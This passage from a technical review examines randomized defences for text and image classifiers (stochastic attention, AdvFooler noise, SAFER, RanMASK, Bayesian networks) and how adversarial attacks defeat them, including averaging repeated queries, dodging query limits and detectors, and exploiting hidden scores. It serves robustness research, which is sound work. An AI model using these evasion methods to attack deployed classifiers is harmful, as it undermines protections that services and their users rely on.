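| Dataset | Task | Clean accuracy (%) | HackAttend success (%) | Random masking success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | Logical reasoning | 51.8 | 100.0 | 77.9 |
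| HellaSWAG | Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.6 | 99.9 | 88.4 |
| DREAM | Questions about dialogues | 64.7 | 98.9 | 61.7 |
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.9 | 27.4 | 0.6 |

Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on a few key words, while the other tasks depend more on how words relate to each other. BERT's poor performance on the other three tasks probably also matters, since answers that are barely right are easy to change. Either way, random changes to attention that hardly affect a sentiment classifier could seriously reduce accuracy on other tasks. The only classification tasks on which Shen and colleagues tested masking were sentiment, toxicity and spam, so the drop in clean accuracy may not be as small on reasoning tasks.

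The companion defence, S-Attend, randomly blocks each attention weight in every head with a fixed probability of 10%, 20% or 50%. Liong and colleagues say this happens "during training", so the finished model is presumably deterministic. If so, S-Attend, like Alignment Attention, can help only by improving the model's parameters. S-Attend closely resembles dropout on the attention weights, which BERT's standard settings already include at 10%.

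S-Attend's results against word attacks look excellent. The table gives BERT-base's percentage accuracy on unaltered texts and on texts altered by TextFooler (TF) or BERT-Attack (BA). FreeLB and CreAT are forms of adversarial training that make damaging changes to the model's internal vectors instead of the input words. The S-Attend rows use the best masking probability for each dataset.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | TF | BA |
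|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | Ordinary | 51.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| | FreeLB | 50.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| | CreAT | 49.0 | 46.6 | 48.0 |
| | With TextFooler texts added | 47.8 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| | S-Attend (50%) | 52.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| DREAM | Ordinary | 64.7 | 19.3 | 3.8 |
| | FreeLB | 65.1 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| | CreAT | 65.0 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| | With TextFooler texts added | 57.4 | 55.6 | 54.1 |
| | S-Attend (20%) | 64.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 |

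However, these figures probably do not come from attacks on the defended models. Liong and colleagues call the altered texts "adversarial augmented test sets", which suggests that they prepared the texts once, most likely on the ordinary model, and reused them on the other models. That would make this a transfer attack and would also explain why every defence in the table, however it works, keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy on ReClor.

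FreeLB's results elsewhere support this reading. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, BERT-base with FreeLB scored 92.0% on unaltered SST-2 texts but only 8.6% under TextFooler, compared with 6.6% for ordinary training. The datasets differ, but this is far below the near-perfect protection in the table above. The table does not include a second BERT with ordinary training and a different random seed, which might also have resisted many of the prepared texts.

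S-Attend protected much less against HackAttend. When HackAttend blocked 1% of connections, its success rate stayed at 100% on ReClor and fell only from 98.9% to 97.5% on DREAM. When it blocked 0.1%, its success rate fell from 99.6% to 87.1% on ReClor and from 91.2% to 85.1% on DREAM.

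## Adding noise to hidden layers

Hoang and colleagues introduced the AdvFooler defence in 2023 and revised it in 2024. It adds random noise to the hidden layers of an ordinary trained model each time the model runs. Because the model isn't retrained, any protection can't come from better parameters, as it might with stochastic attention. The noise also averages zero, so it has no obvious equivalent of the fixed change that gave masking much of its protection against adversarial texts prepared in advance. This makes AdvFooler the clearest test so far of whether unpredictable answers alone can stop an attacker's search for word substitutions.

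Each layer of a transformer passes a vector for every token to the next layer. These vectors are the model's hidden state. In the published algorithm, AdvFooler adds noise $\epsilon_l$ to the hidden state $z_l$ before each layer $h_l$:

$$z_{l+1} = h_l(z_l + \epsilon_l), \qquad \epsilon_l \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I)$$

Every entry of $\epsilon_l$ is a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\nu$. The defender raises $\nu$ until clean accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount, at most 1% in these experiments.

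Hoang and colleagues assume that noise this small leaves the model's average answer unchanged. If so, any text that fools the original model also fools the noisy one on average. The noise is meant only to make such texts harder to find.

### How the noise reaches the importance score

Suppose the noise enters at one layer. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state there for text $x$, and let $g_y$ be the rest of the model, which turns that state into a score for the correct label $y$. For small noise $v$, a first-order approximation gives

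$$g_y(h(x)+v) \approx g_y(h(x)) + \nabla g_y(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The importance score of a word $w_i$ is the difference between two runs, one on the full text and one on the text without the word. Each run has its own noise, $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the attacker sees

$$I^{\text{new}}_{w_i} \approx I_{w_i} + \nabla g_y(h(x)) \cdot v_1 - \nabla g_y(h(x_{\backslash w_i})) \cdot v_2$$

The dot product of a fixed vector $a$ with noise of variance $\nu$ is normally distributed with variance $\nu\|a\|^2$, because each entry $a_j$ contributes $\nu a_j^2$. The two runs are independent, so their variances add:

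$$I^{\text{new}}_{w_i} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(I_{w_i},\; \nu\big(\|\nabla g_y(h(x))\|^2 + \|\nabla g_y(h(x_{\backslash w_i}))\|^2\big)\Big)$$

Theorem 3.1 in the AdvFooler paper has the same form but leaves out the squares. This looks like a slip in the last line of the proof, since the earlier steps match the derivation above. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023), a related paper on images with several of the same authors, gives the variance with the squared norm. With gradient norms of 3 and 4 and $\nu = 0.01$, the correct standard deviation is 0.5, while the printed formula gives 0.26. The slip doesn't affect the experiments or the conclusion that more noise makes the scores less reliable.

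The derivation also shows that only the noise in the shortened texts, half of the total, can change the ranking of the words. TextFooler queries the full text only once, so the noise in that query, $v_1$, raises or lowers every word's score by the same amount.

Words with similar scores swap places in the attack's ranking with far less noise than words whose scores are far apart. In the earlier worked example, the gap is wide enough that the noise in each confidence score would need a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the attack to rank "performance" above "perfect" one time in ten.

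Hoang and colleagues show the effect on two news texts. In the first, adding noise changes the most important word from "Airlines" to "Yesterday". In the second, several unimportant words also rank higher with noise. Two examples are too few to show how often the most important word changes.

According to the AdvFooler paper, the method protects a model because the noise leads the attack to change words that matter little. But the noise also affects the choice of substitutes, and in the film-review comparison by Ren and colleagues, this choice lowered accuracy much more than the ranking of words did. The main results don't separate the two effects.

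### Results on news and film reviews

Hoang and colleagues attacked BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics, and IMDB, a set of long film reviews. They ran three attacks from TextAttack on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The attacks could change at most 30% of the words in a news text and 10% in a review, choosing from up to 50 candidate replacements for each word.

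The table gives attack success rates in percent, without and then with AdvFooler. The last column gives TextFooler's average number of queries.

| Model and data | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | Queries (TextFooler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 60.9 → 45.9 | 62.6 → 45.9 | 50.6 → 42.9 | 317 → 701 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 56.2 → 42.8 | 58.9 → 44.9 | 49.4 → 38.4 | 336 → 717 |
| BERT, IMDB | 87.2 → 47.3 | 90.1 → 53.4 | 90.4 → 55.8 | 439 → 2,759 |
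| RoBERTa, IMDB | 87.8 → 32.0 | 92.6 → 33.6 | 91.3 → 47.0 | 456 → 3,255 |

The attack success rate falls in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 13 points on AG News and 45 on IMDB. These differences are more reliable than those in the 2021 test on ALBERT. The defence is added to a model that has already been trained, so variation between training runs can't explain the differences. With about 940 attacks on each model, the standard error is also only about 2.3 points.

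The larger gain on IMDB may come from the length of the reviews. A single word usually matters less in a long text, so many importance scores are close together and noise can easily reorder them. The 10% limit on edits also means that each wasted edit leaves the attacker fewer to use on words that matter.

Ranking takes the same number of queries with or without the defence, so all the extra queries come from the search for substitutes. Part of the increase is probably because more attacks fail, and a failed attack keeps searching until it runs out of substitutes to try.

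As with random masking, some of these successful texts would probably fail if the noise were drawn again. Nguyen and colleagues use a stricter definition of success against a randomized model, under which the altered input must make the model's average output wrong. AdvFooler might do better by that standard.

### Where the noise goes

An appendix compares five places to add the noise in BERT. The figures in the main table match those for noise on the classification token alone, so they don't come from the algorithm as published. BERT adds this token at the start of every text, and the classifier uses the token's final vector to choose a label. The noise goes into the token's attention output in every layer.

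These are TextFooler's success rates against BERT in percent:

| Where the noise goes | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.9 | 87.2 |
| Word vectors at the input | 51.5 | 69.5 |
| Attention input, all tokens | 47.7 | 68.1 |
| Attention input, classification token | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Attention output, all tokens | 48.4 | 66.3 |
| Attention output, classification token | 45.9 | 47.3 |

Adding noise to the attention input of all tokens is the closest match to the published algorithm. This version reduces TextFooler's success rate on IMDB by 19 points, to 68.1%, instead of by 40 points. On AG News the difference is small. Noise helps against TextFooler in all five places, but the largest gains depend on choosing the best place, apparently from results on the same test data.

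Noise in the wrong place can help an attacker. BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News rose from 50.6% to 57.5% when noise was added to the classification token's attention input.

For RoBERTa, the best place to add noise was less consistent. The main AG News results use noise on the attention outputs of all tokens, while the IMDB results seem to use it on the classification token. The appendix appears to include a second run of that IMDB setting, and its accuracy under attack differs from the main table by 0.8 to 1.9 points. This gives a rough idea of how much the results vary between runs.

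Hoang and colleagues also added noise to only the first, middle or last layers of a model on AG News. Noise in early layers gave more protection than noise in late ones, and noise in all layers gave much more protection than noise in any one group. The formula helps to explain both results because, to first order, independent noise in several layers adds up, and noise in one layer has more effect where the gradient is larger.

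Nguyen and colleagues measured those gradients in ViT, a transformer that classifies images. The average gradient norm fell from 0.615 at layer 1 to 0.214 at layer 11, so the same noise causes about eight times as much variance in the output when added at layer 1 as at layer 11. Accuracy under one query attack was 77.3% with noise at layer 1 and 48.3% with noise at layer 11. The relationship was weaker in VGG, a convolutional network, where noise at the layer with the second-largest gradient gave the least protection against that attack.

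### Comparison with randomizing the words

Two older defences randomize the input words instead of the hidden state. Both train the model on randomized texts, then run it on many randomized copies of a text and combine the answers.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace each word with a random choice from up to 100 related words. The model's answer is the label that most copies receive. This allows a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. Let $p_1$ be the share of copies that receive the correct label and $p_2$ the share for the runner-up. Ye and colleagues prove that no allowed substitution can change the answer if

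$$p_1 - p_2 > 2q, \qquad q = 1 - \prod_j q_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the smallest overlap between the set of random replacements for word $j$ and the set for any of its synonyms, and the product runs over the words an attacker could change. If an attacker can change three words and each overlap is 95%, then $q = 0.14$, so the correct label must lead by 29 percentage points. On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of texts for BERT against an attacker who could replace every word.

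RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2023) hides random words instead of replacing them. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies the same idea to models that rank documents, explains that a random mask is unlikely to leave all the altered words visible. If an attacker changes three words and the defence masks 90% of the text, about 73% of the masked copies contain none of the three. The copies also lose most of the original text, which can lower accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's accuracy on AG News as 96.2% with 40% of words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked.

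Hoang and colleagues ran both defences alongside AdvFooler. The table gives BERT's clean accuracy (%), TextFooler's success rate (%) and the time needed to classify the IMDB test set.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, success | IMDB, clean | IMDB, success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 60.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 75 |
| SAFER | 94.4 | 50.1 | 92.1 | 45.6 | 1,772 |
| RanMASK | 90.1 | 38.9 | 92.6 | 61.1 | 1,752 |
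| AdvFooler | 93.7 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 47.3 | 77 |

AdvFooler is the second most robust defence on both datasets. It adds 2.6% to the running time, whereas SAFER and RanMASK each add more than 2,200%.

RanMASK leads on AG News but loses about 5 points of clean accuracy. When Hoang and colleagues retrained it to mask 30% of words instead of 90%, its clean accuracy rose to 93.5%, close to AdvFooler's, but TextFooler's success rate jumped to 74.1%, which is higher than with no defence.

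AdvFooler reduces accuracy on AG News by more than the paper states. The revised paper lists a drop of 0.53 points for BERT, but the accuracies it reports are 95.14% without noise and 93.67% with it, a drop of 1.47 points. The 0.53 figure matches the first version of the paper, which gave the accuracy without noise as 94.20%. That 94.20% also matches the accuracy implied by the attack results, so it was probably measured on only the 1,000 attacked texts. The real drop therefore seems to exceed the 1% limit that Hoang and colleagues set. On IMDB the drop is only 0.24 points.

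SAFER and RanMASK depend on averaging. Hoang and colleagues also applied each method's randomization to an ordinary BERT model, using only one random copy per query. On AG News, accuracy under all three attacks fell to 0% with random masking and was 38 to 44% with random synonyms, compared with 35 to 47% with no defence. A single random copy changes the model's output much more than AdvFooler's noise does, so the attack is more likely to get a wrong answer by chance. Unpredictability therefore helps only if the noise is large enough to disrupt the search but small enough to leave most answers correct.

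SAFER's certificate covers only substitutions from its own synonym table, which requires a word-vector similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler can use words outside that table, which most likely explains SAFER's 45.6% success rate on IMDB despite the certificate.

Other researchers report very different success rates for TextFooler against SAFER with BERT on IMDB. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) report 74.1% in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, using TextAttack's default settings with no extra limits. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2022) report 7.1% in *Word Level Robustness Enhancement*, allowing only five candidates for each word. AdvFooler's results are also specific to the limits that Hoang and colleagues placed on the attacks.

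### More noise, better training and hard labels

As Hoang and colleagues raised $\nu$, accuracy under attack improved and clean accuracy hardly changed, but beyond a certain point both fell. The researchers therefore recommend the largest $\nu$ that keeps the loss of clean accuracy acceptable. They chose $\nu$ using the test set, which probably makes the reported trade-off look slightly better than it would on new data.

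Returning the same confidence for every text would also block every attack that relies on confidence, but it would make the confidence useless. Hoang and colleagues checked that AdvFooler's confidence remains meaningful by measuring calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Adding noise lowered the error from 3.9% to 2.3% on AG News but raised it from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB.

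Another test combined the noise with two training methods: FreeLB, the form of adversarial training described earlier, and InfoBERT, which uses information theory to favour more reliable features. These are BERT's accuracies under TextFooler in percent:

| Training | AG News, no noise | AG News, noise | IMDB, no noise | IMDB, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 50.1 | 11.9 | 49.1 |
| FreeLB | 49.9 | 63.2 | 28.9 | 50.3 |
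| InfoBERT | 47.5 | 64.8 | 25.3 | 51.7 |

On AG News, FreeLB alone adds 13.1 points, noise alone adds 13.3, and the two together add 26.4. Better training and unpredictable answers can therefore improve robustness separately, with gains that add up. On IMDB, the gains overlap almost completely, with FreeLB adding only 1.2 points and InfoBERT 2.6 once the noise is on.

Noise also helped in a hard-label attack, where the attacker sees no confidence scores. The attack starts with a heavily altered text that the model gets wrong, then moves it back towards the original while the label stays wrong. BERT's accuracy under this attack was 58.3% without noise, and 78.8%, 83.3% and 85.7% at three increasing noise levels. This is probably because the search ends close to the boundary between two labels, where a little noise can change the answer.

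All of these tests used standard attacks. Hoang and colleagues write in their limitations section that they did not consider an attacker who averages repeated answers, although an appendix includes such a test.

### How far this applies to sampled attention

AdvFooler shows that noise alone can make a standard search for word substitutions fail more often. Unpredictable outputs may therefore have caused BABN's smaller gains in 2021, if Zhang and colleagues attacked it with sampled weights.

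The size of the noise may also be very different. Hoang and colleagues used about as much as the model could tolerate, but the spread of BABN's weights on the attacked datasets is unknown.

AdvFooler's noise can move the attention output in any direction, but sampling can move it only along differences between the tokens' values. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the sampled weights and the ordinary ones, sampling changes the output from $WV$ to $WV + \Delta V$, and each row of $\Delta$ adds up to zero because both sets of weights add up to 1. In the earlier two-token example, one draw moved the output from 2.4 to 0.2, but if both tokens had had the value 4, the same draw would have changed nothing. The protection from sampled attention could therefore vary a lot between texts, even with the same spread of weights.

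The larger difference is that stochastic attention changes training. RSMI, proposed by Moon and colleagues, is closer in this respect because it adds noise to several hidden layers both in training and in use. During the attacks, they averaged the model's raw outputs over repeated runs so that noisy confidence scores would not make it seem more robust than it was. With a version of RSMI that masks no words at test time, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 61.7% on IMDB, compared with 93.5% for ordinary training. On AG News it was 34.8%, compared with 82.1%.

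Averaging removes much of the noise that an attacker sees, so a large part of this gain probably comes from training. Moon and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a model trained with random masks but no hidden-layer noise. With one masked word, the attack success rate rose from 86.7% for a single random copy to 100% when the model combined 50 copies, so most of that model's protection had come from unpredictable answers. But RSMI's training also masks important words and makes damaging changes to the word vectors, so its results don't isolate the effect of training with hidden-layer noise.

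## What happens when the attacker allows for randomness

An attacker can remove much of a randomized model's noise by submitting each text several times and averaging the answers. Suppose that removing one word lowers the model's confidence by 0.30 on average and removing another lowers it by 0.20, and that each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between the two measurements then averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a single measurement of each word ranks them wrongly about 24% of the time. With the mean of $n$ measurements, the chance is

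$$P(\text{wrong order}) = P\!\left(Z > \frac{0.30-0.20}{0.10\sqrt{2/n}}\right)$$

where $Z$ has a standard normal distribution. The last two columns give the number of queries needed to rank every word in a text, including those for the full text.

| Measurements averaged | Chance of wrong order | Queries, 20 words | Queries, 215 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 21 | 216 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 105 | 1,080 |
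| 10 | 1.3% | 210 | 2,160 |
| 25 | 0.02% | 525 | 5,400 |

The attacker can also average over repeated queries when choosing substitutes. Without a defence, TextFooler needed 166 queries per 20-word review, so repeating every query 25 times would take about 4,150. Measuring every word once and repeating only for words whose scores are close would take fewer queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) proposes search methods meant to avoid the usual first step of one query per word, which would leave more queries for averaging.

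Hoang and colleagues accept that averaging should work against AdvFooler in principle, because it would give importance scores similar to those of the undefended model.

### Limits, detection and hidden scores

The defender can limit queries, but the limit has to be tight to stop an attacker from repeating them. *DiffuseDef* (2024), which proposes a defence for text classifiers, counts a classifier as robust if it keeps giving the right answer within a set number of attempts. In the AdvFooler experiments, the limit was 50 queries per word, or 10,750 for a 215-word review. TextFooler averaged 439 queries on long reviews when the classifier had no defence, so an attacker could typically repeat every query 20 times and stay within that limit.

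Identical queries are also easy to detect. A defender could store the first answer to each text and return it every time, which would make exact repeats useless. The attacker could then make trivial changes to the text, so the defender would need to detect similar queries too. Since every word-substitution search sends many similar texts, a good detector would also help defend a model with no randomness.

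Hiding the confidence scores is a stronger defence, because the attacker then sees only the label, and deleting one word rarely changes it. But randomness can leak some of the hidden information. If a noisy model mislabels one version of a text on 5% of runs and another on 10%, the second is probably closer to the point where the model's usual label changes. Telling those two rates apart takes about 220 runs of each version, so this attack would need many queries.

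A service can also return distorted scores. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply an image classifier's raw outputs by a random positive number, which changes the confidence but never the label. They tested this and three other randomized defences against Square, an image attack that uses confidence scores but no gradients. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The first three columns are for attacks with 1,000 search steps, and the last is from a separate test with up to 10,000 queries and no averaging.

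| What the defence randomizes | 1 answer per step | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 | Longer search, no averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels (smaller noise setting) | 56.8 | 77.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| Hidden layers | 58.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 | 70.9 |
| Outputs, by adding noise | 56.5 | 66.4 | 69.9 | 66.2 |
| Outputs, by scaling (0.5 to 10) | 40.5 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 59.9 |

The hidden-layer defence, by Nguyen and colleagues, is AdvFooler's counterpart for images. Averaging made the attack more successful against all four defences. But averaging ten answers uses up to 10,000 queries, and a longer search without averaging did about as well with the same number. Without a defence, Square succeeded on every image after about 115 queries on average, so the noise still greatly increased the number of queries an attack needed. A greedy word search has a limited list of words and substitutes to try, so an attacker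 on text has more reason to use spare queries for averaging.

Averaging does not remove a distortion that is the same every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that a defence that adds such a distortion held up against averaging. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also recommends the deterministic version of its method because the randomized version is open to adaptive attacks. But an attacker may be able to learn a fixed pattern. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked an older deterministic defence that reverses the direction of the scores in places. When they made Square switch direction whenever it got stuck, its success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4%.

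### The 2018 critique

Research on images had already shown that randomness can make a model look more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. The designers had claimed that these defences could withstand white-box attackers, who know both the model and its defence but not the random numbers the defence will draw.

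Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. They made it harder to compute a useful gradient, but altered images that could fool the model still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

With a randomized defence, a gradient from one run may point in a direction that works only for that run's random numbers. The remedy is to average over many runs at every step of the attack, a method called expectation over transformation:

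$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here $t_i$ is one random draw of the defence and $f$ is the classifier's output. One of the defeated defences randomly resized and padded each image. Another switched off some of the network's internal signals at random, keeping strong ones more often. This resembles sampled attention, which also randomly changes how much each signal contributes. Accuracy fell to 0% with both defences. A network with adversarial training, which has no randomness when it runs, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

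### Re-testing Bayesian neural networks

Bayesian neural networks are a closer comparison to BABN. Training gives them a distribution over their parameters instead of one fixed set, and they average the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution. BABN uses similar mathematics, but its parameters are fixed after training and only its attention weights vary. The experiments below all use image models, most of them small, so they do not directly test stochastic attention.

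*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti et al., 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect robustness. Real images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A large enough network with unlimited data fits the correct answers everywhere on that surface, so its error can change only in directions that lead off it. For every network whose error rises in one of these directions, another network fits the data equally well but its error falls in that direction. If the prior favours neither, the two are equally likely and their gradients cancel, so an attacker who averages gradients across networks gets zero.

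The proof assumes unlimited data, a very large network and the exact posterior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to these conditions. The theorem also covers only points on the surface, but an attack that starts from a random nearby point is already off it.

Their experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They trained the networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way of sampling from the posterior, or with variational inference. Each attack could change a pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the gradient, PGD takes several smaller steps, and the random attack ignores the gradient. These are the accuracies under attack in percent:

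| Data and training | Random | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Random changes and single-step FGSM each did more damage than PGD in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took the success of the random attack as evidence that the gradients had vanished. But Athalye and colleagues had listed both patterns as warning signs that a gradient attack is not working properly.

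Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code and found three problems:

- The attack applied the softmax twice. With ten classes, this turns a probability of 1.00 into 0.23, which weakens the signal that the attack follows.
- The networks' raw outputs were so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero.
- The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' errors instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's error.

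The third problem is that averaging the networks' errors can direct the attack mostly at a network it has already fooled. For the usual error measure, $-\log p$, where $p$ is a network's probability for the correct answer, the gradient is proportional to $1/p$. If one network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, the second network gets 90 times the weight.

With these problems fixed, PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST from the reported 97.0% to 2.2% for HMC, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational inference. The comparison may not be exact, because the re-test apparently allowed pixel changes of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

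Feng and colleagues also trained their own models using HMC and three approximate methods. One of these, Monte Carlo dropout, works like the dropout defence that Shen and colleagues tested on text. The attack averaged predictions over 10 draws at each of its 40 steps, and the model averaged 100 draws for its final answer. This table gives accuracy in percent before and after PGD. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST models are four-layer convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 models are larger ResNet-18s.

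| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 → 1.1 | 92.3 → 8.0 | 93.5 → 4.7 |
| HMC | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.3 → 6.7 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 → 0.5 | 93.0 → 5.4 | 94.1 → 4.2 |
| Variational, over parameters | 99.2 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 94.8 → 5.3 |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 93.5 → 5.2 |

The Bayesian networks were no more robust than ordinary ones, and tests with smaller pixel changes showed no clear advantage either. HMC is too slow for large networks, so the HMC results come from networks with only about 100,000 parameters.

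The spread between draws might still help flag attacked inputs, since measuring uncertainty is the main purpose of most Bayesian models. Feng and colleagues tested this with an attack that first fools the model and then lowers its uncertainty. On a scale where 87.5 is perfect detection, 50 is random and 12.5 is the worst possible, the three approximate methods scored between 17.5 and 27.3 on MNIST. HMC scored 60.2, only a little better than random.

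This is strong evidence against the earlier experiments, but it does not refute the theorem, which Feng and colleagues accept. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that Bayesian networks also resist attacks that use no gradients, and *Attacking Bayes* did not repeat those tests. Such networks may well be harder to fool with a query attack, but they are not robust, because the gradient attacks prove that damaging changes exist.

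### Randomized defences in 2025 and 2026

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested randomized smoothing as a way to protect a confidence score for models that answer questions about images. An attack that ignored the smoothing hardly moved the score, but one that averaged over the smoothing's randomness moved it up to 19 times as far. Wrong answers then usually scored higher than right ones.

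Some defences do better. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that its image defence kept more than 50% accuracy on two models under adaptive attacks, including ones that average over the randomness, while two older defences fell below 10%. This result depends on how strong the attacks were. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tested a randomized image model with averaging, longer attacks, a query attack and transfer attacks, and still warns that a stronger adaptive attack might lower the model's accuracy further.

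Averaging also does not control which random numbers the model will draw when it receives the finished input. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore treats an averaging attack as a kind of transfer attack, from the draws the attacker used to the one the defender will use. In the image defences it examined, attacks prepared for different fixed draws produced changes with an average correlation of only 0.08. With sampled attention, different draws probably share more weaknesses, because they all use the same parameters and the same values for the tokens.

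### Whether text is harder to attack

Gradient attacks on images are still relevant to text, even though words are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but cannot move a word slightly in the direction of a gradient. This makes white-box attacks on text more awkward, but it is not much of an obstacle to the word searches in this literature, which use confidence scores rather than gradients.

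Averaging out the noise may even be easier for word substitutions than for image attacks, because words are discrete. Replacing one important word can change the model's confidence a lot, whereas a small step in an image attack can change it by less than the noise does. The attacker also has only a limited number of substitutes to compare. Discreteness mainly helps the defender when none of the allowed substitutes fools the model on average, but that protection would exist without randomness.

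Direct evidence from text is limited. One hint is that Moon and colleagues' masked model lost all its protection when it combined 50 copies per answer. The defender did the averaging in that case, but averaging by an attacker would remove the same noise.

An attacker who has the parameters of a BAM or BABN model may not need to average. The attacker can run the model with mean weights to search without noise, then submit the result to the version with sampled weights. Feng and colleagues did something similar to a dropout network that classified images as cats or dogs. They attacked it with dropout switched off, used the altered images as the starting point for a second attack with dropout on, and reduced its accuracy to 2%.

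### What a guarantee would take

SAFER and RanMASK both use randomized smoothing, in which the defender takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. This vote already averages over the randomness, so an attacker gains little by averaging too. A certificate based on the vote holds whatever method the attacker uses.

RanMASK classifies many randomly masked copies of a text and takes a vote. Suppose a two-label classifier labels 1,000 copies, each with a random 90% of the words masked, and gets 900 right. With 99.9% confidence, the correct label's share over all possible copies is at least 84%. If an attacker changes any three words, about 73% of the copies have all three masked and are the same as they would have been without the attack. Only the other 27% can change, so the correct label keeps at least 57% of the vote and still wins.

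The proof works because the defender knows how much the random copies of the original text and the altered text overlap. Sampled attention gives no such overlap. Changing a word alters both the distribution of the attention weights and the values they combine. If two tokens both have the value 4, every draw of the weights gives an output of 4. If a substitution changes the first token's value to 5, every draw gives an output above 4, so the two sets of outputs do not overlap. Voting over many draws would make the model's answers steadier, but it would not prove them correct after an attack.

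Other certified methods use no randomness at all. Interval bound propagation follows the range of possible values through every layer, but it is expensive and often too pessimistic. Growth Bound Matrices, from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), instead limit how steeply each output can change with each input. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on the curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes. If $\delta$ is the change in the word vectors, the change in output $i$ satisfies

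$$|F^i(x+\delta)-F^i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

where $M$ bounds the slopes and $T$ bounds the curvature. If no output can change by more than 0.22 and the correct label leads by more than 0.44, no allowed substitution can change the answer. Training adds penalties that keep both $M$ and $T$ small.

The second sum can't tighten this guarantee. $M$ already bounds the slope at every allowed input, so the first sum is enough by itself as long as the straight path from $x$ to $x+\delta$ stays within the allowed range. Any benefit from the curvature penalty must therefore come from its effect on training. That effect may be large, because Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than with Growth Bound Matrices alone.

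Like SAFER's certificate, the guarantee covers only words from a chosen set of synonyms. Bouri and colleagues derive their bounds for convolutional and recurrent networks, not for transformers.

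## What is known about other attacks and larger models

ALBERT-base, with 12 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model with stochastic attention that anyone has attacked. As of 6 December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attack on a generative model (one that writes text instead of choosing a label) that has stochastic attention and at least a billion parameters.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, randomizing how text is split into tokens without changing attention. The table lists this work alongside the defences from earlier sections.

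| Defence | Models attacked (parameters) | Tasks | Attacks | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, BABN | ALBERT-base (12M) | Five GLUE tasks | Word substitution, misspelling | No |
| Alignment Attention (no randomness) | ALBERT-base (12M) | Five GLUE tasks | Word substitution, misspelling | No |
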